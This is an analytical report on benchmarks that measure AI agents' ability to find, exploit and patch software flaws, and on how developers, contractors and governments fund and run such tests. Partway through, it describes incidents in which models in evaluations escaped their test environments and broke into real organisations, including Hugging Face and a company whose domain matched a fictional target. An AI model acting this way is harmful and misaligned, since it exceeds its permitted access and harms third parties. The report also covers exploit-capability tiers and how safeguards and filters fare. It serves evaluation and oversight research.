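Shi and colleagues discarded about half of their candidate flaws because the note on the fix was uninformative or the fix seemed to cover unrelated problems, which left about 1,400. They cut these to 615 by removing flaws with failed builds or missing tests and those rejected in an expert's final review. Later additions brought the set to 920.

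The process also favours flaws that crash a program. The dental clinics' booking program would never qualify, because one patient can read another's record without crashing it. Yet flaws in web applications are a large part of what XBOW and its rivals look for.

### What a crash proves

*CyberGym* (2025) is a large set of this kind, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent receives the vulnerable code and a written description of the flaw. It succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. At first, the best combinations of model and harness succeeded on about 20% of the flaws.

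A success shows that the agent can read a report, find the relevant code in a large project and work out how to reach it. Maintainers do the same when they receive a bug report, so the score is fairly good evidence for a buyer that a tool could confirm reports. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the agent did not discover the flaw and a crash by itself gives an attacker no control over the machine. Crashing the booking program would disrupt 3,000 clinics but would not expose patients' records. The project also led to the discovery of 34 zero-days and 18 incomplete old fixes, which is some evidence that agents can find flaws themselves.

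Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEC-bench Pro* that tests like CyberGym make the agent's job too easy. The programs in those tests accept input through one narrow interface, so an agent can succeed by altering bytes without understanding much of the code, and the description it receives may name the faulty function. Their 344 items come from Linux's kernel (the core of the operating system) and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run web pages' code in Chrome and Firefox. The agent is told which source files to study, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, and has 90 minutes to find an input that triggers the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 201 items, or 58%. It solved 77% of the Linux items but under half of the items for each browser engine.

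Lee and colleagues also measured how often simple graders go wrong. The easiest rule gives credit for any crash. On V8, GPT-5.5 caused a crash on 58 items, but only 49 involved the right flaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 42 and 23, so the rule inflated the weaker model's score more.

A stricter rule like CyberGym's, which also requires the fixed version to run cleanly, had the opposite problem and rejected 204 of the 464 correct answers in the study. This can happen when a fix leaves a neighbouring bug in place or when the fixed version stops with a harmless error. On Linux, the rule would have cut GPT-5.5's score from 77% to 38%. The effect may well be smaller on CyberGym's simpler programs, but a 39-point gap is larger than most differences between competing models.

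Lee and colleagues therefore use an AI judge, which compares how the old, fixed and latest versions behave when given the agent's input. The judge missed 13 of the 464 correct answers and accepted 4 wrong ones.

The time limit also affected the ranking. Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 items and solved 106 overall. Among the runs it finished, it had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 on all three targets. This comparison favors Opus 4.6 because runs on easy items tend to finish sooner, but the overall score still depends on speed as well as skill.

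### Finding the flaw without a description

CyberGym-E2E gives the agent the code and the means to build it, but no description of the flaw. The agent has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. Shi and colleagues count an attempt as a success if the agent's input crashes the program, its patch stops that crash, and the project's own tests still pass, so the agent cannot succeed by deleting the broken feature. The researchers then run the original crashing input for the intended flaw on the patched program to learn whether the agent fixed that flaw or a different one.

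For comparison, the researchers ran an easier version in which the agent receives the crashing input and only has to write the patch. Each run was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, except that runs in the last row had no spending limit.

| Model | Patch only | Found, triggered and patched any flaw | Also fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (first 615 items) | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
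| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The models are nearly equal at patching flaws but differ widely in their ability to find them. About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes involved a different flaw from the intended one. These flaws are real, but an agent that can choose among several bugs in old code may pick the easiest.

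The scores also overstate the quality of some patches. A small fraction passed the checks even though they only added a guard where the program crashed and didn't fix the underlying mistake.

Removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's score by 25 points. The capped score may be more useful to a buyer who plans to scan every change to its code, but a risk assessor should care more about the uncapped score because a state-backed attacker will keep trying after spending $10.

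*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a purely defensive test. (It is unrelated to CVE-Bench. CWE is a catalogue of types of flaw.) The researchers made 250 tasks by putting new flaws of 185 types into real projects. The agent receives the code and a description of what the program should protect, but no hint of what is wrong or how many places need repair. To pass, it must block all the researchers' attacks and keep the program's features working. Because the researchers write an attack for each flaw, the test could include flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing check like the one in the booking program.

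Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67%, and three other models were within three points of it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 58% at 4 cents an attempt, against $1.85 for Opus 5.5. A company with hundreds of neglected applications might reasonably prefer the cheaper model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues keep 150 of the tasks secret, which makes memorised answers unlikely but prevents outsiders from inspecting most of the test.

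CWE-bench tests work close to what Codex Security and CodeMender do. WebExploitBench is the nearest match for the work a bank hires XBOW to do. It is one half of the test suite in *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The agent is given the address of a running web application and must attack it from outside, without the source code. The set has 110 flaws in 15 applications. Of these, 18 were undisclosed, 56 were already public, and the researchers added 36 themselves.

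GPT-5.5 did best, exploiting 16.1% of the flaws on average over three attempts. When the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable and what type of flaw each had, it exploited 33.0%. Its main difficulty was exploring the site. It found 35% of flaws that were two steps from the front page and only 11% of those six steps away. The score excludes real flaws outside the test's list, although the agents found some, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular tool for making images with AI.

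The tasks in the other half of the suite start after a break-in and cover eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of those tasks.

Refusals complicate all these comparisons. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which suits buyers, since a tool that refuses is useless to them. Liu and colleagues exclude refused runs from their network scores, including 12 by Claude Opus 4.7. Neither method shows what the model could have done with its safeguards off, which a risk assessor needs to know because someone may get around them.

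### From a crash to control of the machine

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models mostly with safeguards off, through trusted-access programmes, but a model could still refuse because of its training.

Their test starts where CyberGym ends, by giving the agent the code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it. The agent then has two hours to turn this into an exploit that runs unauthorized code on the target. The 898 items, published in May 2026, cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel.

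Each target contains a hidden string, as in a capture-the-flag exercise, and the agent can reach it only by gaining privileges it should not have. An AI judge then reviews the run to check that the agent used the intended flaw, since old software often has other flaws that are easier to exploit.

Software in everyday use also has general defences that make flaws harder to exploit, such as moving a program's memory to an unpredictable place each time it starts. In ExploitGym, researchers can switch these defences on or off. Wang and colleagues produced the main results with them off, then switched them on and reran the items each model had solved.

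| Model | Hidden strings captured | Successes, defences off | Successes, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, a research model that Anthropic had not released to the public, is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on successes but only slightly ahead on captured strings. The gap is wider on successes because the judge disallowed 90 of GPT-5.5's captures for using a different flaw. Wang and colleagues prefer to count successes, the stricter measure, because this allows a controlled comparison and because defenders often need to know how serious a particular flaw is. An attacker does not care which flaw gets them in, so captured strings are arguably the better measure of danger.

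With defences on, Mythos Preview still solved 29% of the items it had solved with them off, and GPT-5.5 solved 18%. These figures are more realistic than those with defences off, but they may be a little low, because a model that failed an item with defences off had no chance to solve it with them on. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better, still solving 8 of its 22 items, compared with 3 of 12 for Mythos Preview.

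The score of 157 out of 898 is hard to judge because the highest possible score is unknown. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody has written a working exploit for every item. The time limit also matters. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after half an hour, but when the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still gaining successes well after the second hour. Including these longer runs, the models together solved 239 different items.

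The top two entrants also faced slightly different conditions. Mythos Preview, which the researchers tested in collaboration with Anthropic, had an extra file of instructions. Only a Claude-based judge checked its successes, while judges from both Anthropic and OpenAI checked GPT-5.5's. In a comparison with human reviewers, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used another flaw, and the OpenAI judge made no mistakes. A similar error rate could explain a few of Mythos Preview's successes but not its lead of 37.

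Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped. Better elicitation might have kept it going, so its 7 successes may reflect its persistence more than its skill.

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on, and the filters blocked every attempt, usually before the agent had done anything. This is useful evidence about safeguards, which most of these tests do not examine. But the agent used ordinary prompts, so the result does not show how well the filters would stop someone trying to get around them.

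### Credit for partial progress

A model that fails an ExploitGym item may have been one step from success or nowhere near it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), also published in May, divides exploitation into 16 capabilities in five tiers, with Tier 1 the highest.

| Tier | What the agent has shown | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the part of the code that the fix changed | 2 |
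| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | It can control memory inside the engine's protected area | 4 |
| 2 | It can locate or control memory outside that area | 5 |
| 1 | It can redirect the program and run its own code | 2 |

The test uses 41 software flaws, all in V8, and leaves the normal defences on. For each flaw, the agent receives a short description and the patch, as an attacker exploiting an n-day would.

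A program grades the agent's work, without an AI judge. To test whether an agent can read a forbidden part of memory, for example, the program puts a random number there and requires the agent to return it. The agent must succeed in three rounds, with a new number each time. An answer copied from a published exploit therefore fails if it relies on a fixed location in memory. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed locations written into them, and none earned credit that way.

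Suppose a model is working on one of the flaws. By turn 30, its input reaches the changed code, which earns both Tier 5 capabilities. By turn 70, it has triggered the flaw in all three of the ways that count for Tier 4. By turn 180, it has shown three of the four Tier 3 capabilities. It spends the rest of the run trying to escape the protected area and fails. Its score is 8 out of 16, with Tier 3 as the highest tier reached. The same work would count as a complete success on CyberGym and a complete failure on ExploitGym.

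ExploitBench gives each model three runs per flaw and combines the results. If the second run stops at Tier 4 and the third earns the missing Tier 3 capability, the model's score for that flaw rises to 9. A model that earned all nine capabilities in every run would get the same score, so the combined score measures the best a model can do but not how reliably it does it.

The next table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one capability in a given tier. The last column is the average cost of one run.

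| Model | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran its own code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

These results come from the main arm of the study, in which every model used the same simple harness. None of the eight public models managed to run its own code in that arm. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw with OpenAI's Codex harness, in a run that cost $17.80. A pass-or-fail test in the main arm would have given all eight public models zero, hiding a difference that gives risk assessors an early warning: some models regularly reached Tier 3, while others could barely trigger the flaws.

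Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models during a run, for example by reminding them how many turns remained. Coaching raised GPT-5.5's Tier 3 count from 13 to 22 but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended early with technical failures. It therefore reversed the two models' ranking on this measure.

Each run ends after 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose this limit because a time limit puts models at a disadvantage if their provider is slow that day, and a spending limit does the same to expensive models. Within ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models took about eight times as many turns as others. A turn limit is uneven too, since some models write about three times as much per turn as others, and it doesn't account for cost, which both buyers and criminals have to pay. Mythos Preview's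 123 runs would cost about $25,000 at the average price. That is still small compared with the possible reward, since Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws against the current version of V8.

Mythos Preview used 44% of the flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, but solved only 9% of the V8 items in ExploitGym when defences were on. Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap. ExploitBench supplied the patch, allowed three runs and did not have ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws also came from automated searches and may have been hard or impossible to exploit.

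OpenAI's Astra has since achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench. A perfect score is not evidence that a model can find unknown flaws, because the agent is given a known flaw to exploit.

### Scores in money

Scoring agents by the percentage of tasks they complete gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a severe one. For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had earned bounties of $10 to $30,485. They set three tasks for each flaw: find it, exploit it after reading the original report, and patch it. Agents that found or patched a flaw were credited with the value of its bounty.

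Scoring an agent by the percentage of flaws it handles can give a very different result from scoring it by the bounties it earns. OpenAI's Codex, running the model o4-mini, patched 90% of the flaws and earned $14,422. That is less than half the largest single bounty, so the agent apparently missed the most valuable flaw in the set. The best agent at finding flaws, Codex with the model o3, found 12.5% of them, worth $3,720. Zhang and colleagues also report $69,508 worth of completed patching, but this total combines eight agents' results, so it counts many of the bounties several times.

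The dollar figure is useful to a buyer such as a bank, which can compare it with the price of the tool, because a bounty is roughly what the bank would otherwise have paid a human bug hunter. It is less useful to a risk assessor, because a small company might pay $100 for a report of a flaw that could cost its customers millions. Zhang and colleagues put no dollar figure on the exploit task, and they say the harm from attacks is harder to quantify.

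Some researchers test agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically, because an exploit's proceeds can be measured as the money it takes. Anthropic introduced SCONE-bench, which adds up simulated thefts from 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. In these simulations, three models together took $4.6 million from contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*.

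Anthropic overstates such results when it calls them a "concrete lower bound" on the economic impact of its agents' cyber skills. Attackers had already exploited every contract in the set, so the test shows that agents can repeat old thefts, but not how much they would add to the total stolen. The sum also depends on very few cases. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports that two contracts accounted for more than 90% of the simulated takings from the recent attacks.

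A smaller experiment gives a better idea of the extra harm. Agents searched 2,849 new contracts in which nobody had reported a flaw and found two zero-days. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulation and cost about $3,476 to run, for a profit of about $218.

By comparison, GPT-5.5 made a simulated $57.4 million in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), another test built on past attacks. It attempted 200 cases at a cost of $2.39 each, or less than $500 in all. GPT-5.5 is the newer model, but much of the difference must come from the choice of targets. *CyberChainBench* used contracts that attackers had already robbed, while most of the 2,849 new contracts probably had nothing to steal or no flaw to exploit.

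Profit can still be a useful measure if the targets are realistic. Zhuo and colleagues say that criminals can profit from agents that usually fail. Whether that is right depends on the cost of an attempt and the average takings, and a success rate alone doesn't measure either.

### The eight tests compared

None of these tests covers the whole of OpenAI's first condition for Critical, from finding unknown flaws in hardened systems to exploiting them unaided.

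| Test | What the agent receives | What it must do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Code and a description of the flaw | Trigger the flaw | Discovery, control of the machine, repair |
| CyberGym-E2E | Code and the means to build it | Find, trigger and patch a flaw | Control of the machine, flaws that cause no crash |
| SEC-bench Pro | Code, the files to study, the type of flaw and the expected error | Trigger the flaw | Control of the machine, repair |
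| ExploitGym | Code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Run its own code on the target | Discovery, repair, partial progress |
| ExploitBench | Code, a description and the patch | Get as far as it can through five tiers | Discovery, repair, any target except V8 |
| BountyBench | Code and a running system, plus details of the flaw for two of the three tasks | Find, exploit or patch a flaw | The cost of the harm an attack would do |
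| CWE-bench | Code and an account of what to protect | Find and patch every planted flaw | Writing exploits, flaws that arose naturally |
| WebExploitBench | The address of a running web application | Find and exploit flaws from outside | Source code, repair, credit for flaws not on its list |

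## Who builds, runs and pays for the tests

Anyone with enough money can run ExploitBench on a public model, but running it on Mythos Preview required Anthropic's agreement. Test results matter most before a release, while the developer is still choosing safeguards, and at that stage the developer decides who may use the model. Outside testers therefore depend on developers for access, and some also depend on them for fees, computing credits or staff.

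### Academics working with developers

Seven of ExploitGym's sixteen authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Wang and colleagues say that the academics designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped with some of the runs. This arrangement let the academics test models with safeguards off, including one unavailable to the public, and gave the companies a difficult test that outsiders are more likely to trust than one written by company staff.

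Whoever runs a test also makes choices that affect the results. Anthropic itself ran the experiments on Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the only models to get six-hour runs as well as the standard two-hour ones. Wang and colleagues cite cost as the reason. But GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of items in the standard test, compared with 24% for Mythos Preview, so it might have gained at least as much from the extra hours. The longer runs show that Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model, keeps improving with more time, but there is no equivalent result for GPT-5.5, its closest rival. Wang and colleagues also give an estimated cost for every model except Mythos Preview.

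The researchers also used Claude to build part of the test. Some flaws in ordinary programs came without an input that triggers them, so they had Opus 4.6 try to write one and kept only those flaws where it succeeded. This may have biased the set slightly towards flaws that Claude models handle well.

The developer was less involved in ExploitBench. Lee and Brumley used Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic, which also gave them credits for running its models. They say that Anthropic had no part in the measurements or their interpretation. The credits probably mattered a good deal. Coached runs of Mythos Preview cost about $299 each and added roughly $37,000 to the $25,000 for the main arm, which is a lot for a university group to spend on one model.

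Lee and Brumley released their code and the transcripts of the public models' runs, so outsiders can study GPT-5.5's one complete success step by step. They have to take Mythos Preview's 18 complete successes largely on trust.

Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, the bug-bounty company that now sells an AI tester. The paper recommends using its capability scale to judge incoming bug reports, which is close to Bugcrowd's business. Because a program does the grading, this interest could have had little effect on the scores, but it may have influenced the choice of what to measure. Lee and Brumley also recommend using their grader to generate rewards for training models, so a developer that supports such a test may get a training tool as well as a score.

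### Irregular and its shared test environments

Developers also pay contractors for private tests. The best-known is Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs. The technology site CTech reports that Irregular has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic and tests models on tasks ranging from getting past antivirus software to carrying out attacks on their own. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and said that it already earned millions of dollars a year. The individual investors included Assaf Rappaport, head of the security company Wiz. Wiz has been developing its own hacking benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

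Published risk assessments draw directly on Irregular's work. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 cite the company's evaluations under its old name. Sequoia also says that Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, Irregular's method of scoring how difficult a hacking task is. Sequoia is an investor in Irregular, so its account is not independent, but readers can check the citations in the system cards.

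A contractor can afford to build tests that most academics cannot. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark, launched in June 2026 after six months' work, that uses racks of physical phones and routers as well as current versions of widely used software. The agent gets a goal, such as reading a phone's messages, but no hint of where a flaw might be. This comes closer to OpenAI's first condition for Critical than a test that supplies a known flaw. But nobody knows in advance how hard each task is, or whether it is possible. Irregular estimates the difficulty beforehand and its experts review what the model did, so the result depends partly on the judgement of a company that the developers pay.

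Outsiders can check little of this. Irregular described the first FrontierCyber results without naming the models, and promised a fuller report. Readers also can't rerun another test to check its scores, because Irregular keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, as its *CyScenarioBench* explains.

Irregular relies on a small number of developers for both fees and early knowledge of new models. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* says that working with OpenAI and Anthropic gives the company "early visibility into how the landscape is shifting". A client may not mind a high score, since it can also help sell the model, but a contractor whose findings delayed a launch might worry about its next contract. There is no public evidence that Irregular has softened a finding for this reason.

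In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from Irregular's test environments and broken into three real organisations. Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them with access.

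In one exercise, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the match to a human oversight. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one, and attacked it instead.

Models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports Irregular's reply that the Meta case involved the same fault in the test environment and no "sophisticated cyber action".

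Three competitors had therefore relied on the same supplier and run into the same fault. The earliest Anthropic incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them until July. The fault also undermined the measurements, because a model attacking the wrong company is no longer doing the exercise being scored. An error in Irregular's scoring could also affect several developers, and might take longer to find because no company would be hacked as a result.

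Anthropic still wants outside partners. It says they provide independent assessments and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. It has promised stricter checks on its vendors, and by the end of July it was discussing a review of the incidents with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

### XBOW's test of GPT-5

Companies that build products on these models have their own reason to test them, since they have to choose which one to use. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on August 7, 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on capture-the-flag exercises. It could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided, even the easy ones, and did not reach OpenAI's High threshold.

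Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) gave a very different account in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. XBOW had replaced the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in its penetration-testing product with GPT-5.

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other version's flaws found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
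| Median number of steps to build an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms for flaws that expose files | 18% | 0% |

XBOW also tried both versions on live targets from HackerOne, and the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many in the same time. However, for one common type of web flaw, GPT-5 sometimes produced false findings that XBOW's validator accepted.

OpenAI had warned in the system card that its results were probably lower bounds, because a better harness or better elicitation could raise them substantially. De Moor and Ziegler present their findings as a demonstration of this, but their experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they kept XBOW's harness the same and changed the model. Their table shows that GPT-5 beat the earlier models inside XBOW's product. To measure how much the product improved GPT-5's results, they would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks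 without it.

The two companies also compared GPT-5 with different models, OpenAI with o3 and XBOW with models from Anthropic and Google. De Moor and Ziegler link the two comparisons only by remarking that XBOW "didn't get much joy out of o3". If that remark is fair, OpenAI's tests rated GPT-5 and o3 as equal when a professional user found GPT-5 far more useful. That would be a serious failure of elicitation or of the choice of tests. It would matter more to a risk assessor than to a buyer, who can try both models on real work before choosing.

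This does not mean that OpenAI should have rated GPT-5 High. XBOW mostly finds ordinary flaws in web applications, and finding twice as many of them does not show that a model can break into well-defended systems. De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment.

De Moor and Ziegler credit XBOW's specialised tools, its teams of agents and the central coordinator that directs them, rather than GPT-5 alone. XBOW had a clear interest in this explanation. If GPT-5 could do the work alone, customers could go straight to OpenAI, which announced its own security agent, Aardvark, two months later. XBOW's choice of model is more believable than its explanation, because the company builds on several developers' models and would lose business by picking a poor one.

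XBOW has continued to test new models and probably had early access to GPT-5.5. It published its experience with the model on April 23, the date in the model's version name, and said it had already been testing the model (XBOW, 2026). A company might fear losing such access if it published harsh reviews.

### Simbian's test of defenders

Simbian sells AI agents to security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. Its founder and chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, co-wrote *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), which tests how well general models do part of that job. Each model was given between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records at a time, with traces of real attack methods among them. It could query the records like a database and had to report the exact time of each malicious event, without being given any hint of what had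 happened.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models, flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every tactic, or type of step in an attack, such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. Chona and colleagues call this the minimum for using a model without supervision. Opus 4.6 found at least half for 5 of 13 tactics and the other four models for none, so all five failed. The standard is demanding, and the company that set it sells an alternative to these models.

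A week later, a Simbian press release covering 11 models gave Opus 4.6 a much higher figure, an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. Averaging by tactic could explain most of the difference. Suppose an attack leaves 980 records from one tactic and 10 from each of two others. An agent that finds 20 records from the first tactic, 9 from the second and 5 from the third has found 3.4% of all the records, but its average across the three tactics is 47%.

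In the same release, Kumar says that Simbian has achieved 95% accuracy in customers' live environments by using some of these techniques in its own harness. This figure is not a benchmark score, and the release doesn't define accuracy, which can differ greatly from the share of attacks found. If one record in 1,000 is malicious, an agent that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Kumar may mean a more demanding measure. A score for Simbian's product on the company's own benchmark would be more informative, but the release doesn't give one.

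Simbian's earlier benchmark of 100 attack scenarios had more positive results. Intelligent CIO Europe reports that it found general models surprisingly capable of investigating alerts, especially when a clear framework guided them. This is compatible with the later findings, because the later test gave the models raw logs and only a simple harness. Both sets of results give customers a reason to buy guidance from Simbian.

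The benchmark is still useful because it uses recordings of real attack methods, a program marks the answers, and few tests measure this kind of defence. But it cannot support Kumar's broader claim that defence is fundamentally harder than attack, because the attacking agent in CyberGym and ExploitBench gets a description of the flaw, while Simbian's defending agent gets no help.

### What governments add

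Government testers have no product to sell, and they can put rival developers' models through the same test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks for this purpose, one for a 32-step attack on a company and one for a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

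The institute also varied how much computing each model could use per run. Performance rose log-linearly, with each doubling of computing adding about the same amount of progress, and the institute saw no plateau. A score measured with a fixed computing budget therefore understates what the model could do for an attacker with a larger one.

Government testing is partly tied to the commercial market. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* describes the British government as a partner in checking models' cyber capabilities, so the same contractor may influence both the developer's assessment and the government's. Public testers also make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* reports that one of two incidents OpenAI disclosed on August 4 involved the British institute, which had noticed unusual data transfers.

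American agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. Axios reports that leading developers had objected that the existing tests were largely improvised. Secret tests should be harder to train for, but a bank choosing a security product cannot see the results.

### Access, independence and auditors

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and many co-authors argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) that current arrangements give outsiders too little reason for trust. They write that developers usually grant access to private information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can then influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. A reader of a favourable result may not know whether the developer softened or withheld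 an unfavourable one.

Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. A university group that refused every agreement with Anthropic would have had nothing to report about Mythos Preview until much later. Brundage and colleagues accept that good assessment requires private information, and want auditors to get much more of it. They object to the power that developers gain in return for access. ExploitBench suggests that access can be separated from that power, at least partly, since Lee and Brumley accepted access and credits but did the measuring themselves. Even so, Anthropic could have refused them access, and a developer that chooses its testers can favour tests that suit its model.

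The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and at higher levels auditors rely less on a company's unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors deeper access and have them review the whole organisation as well as its models. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now.

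To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want other ways of paying auditors, so that an auditor does not depend on the company it judges. Auditors should also choose the measures. Developers are moving in the other direction on at least one subject, jailbreaks. By July 2026, Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard benchmark for how much harm a jailbreak can do, according to Axios. These companies have the expertise to write the benchmark, but it would also be used to help grade their own safeguards.

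Several of the paper's authors come from organisations that test or audit AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if developers followed the paper's advice. That is a reason to look closely at the proposals, though they would restrict auditors as well as developers.

Standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are still at an early stage, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own testing procedure without checking whether the test harness was any good. Such an audit could have approved OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 and missed the difference that XBOW reported eight days later.

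## How one score serves a launch page and a risk decision

OpenAI tested its model Astra on ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and Astra scored 42.4%. OpenAI published the score on Astra's launch page. It also used the test as evidence that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber danger. Buyers and safety staff needed the same measurement for different purposes.

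### Exploits beside office work

Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented Google's new model on October 28 as its strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". Google DeepMind supports this with a long table of scores, in which hacking tests sit among tests of programming, office work and reading charts. These are some of the rows:

| Test | Task | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
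|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office work | 53.9% | 51.3% | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Programming | 61.2% | 55.0% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| CWE-bench | Finding and patching flaws | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Triggering flaws | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | – |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting flaws | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |

In every row of Google's table, a higher number counts in the model's favour. That makes sense for office work, since hardly anyone is worse off when a model fills in forms correctly. However, Wang and colleagues, who built ExploitGym, warn that higher scores on their test reflect stronger exploitation abilities or risks, "but not necessarily better or safer models overall", and Google's table doesn't include this warning.

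Google had set a different priority eight weeks earlier, when it launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and said it put fixing flaws ahead of exploiting them. Yet of the three cyber tests, Carbon leads Astra by the most on exploiting flaws, at 12.4 points, and by only 3 points on patching them. Carbon also outscored Argon, an earlier Gemini 4 model, by 12.8 points on exploitation and 3 on patching.

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so these gaps don't prove that Google worked harder on exploitation. The September statement was also about a different model. Defenders need exploits to show which flaws are real, and *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered Carbon to vetted defenders. Still, a security buyer who chose Carbon based on this table would be choosing it mainly for its ability to exploit flaws.

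### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

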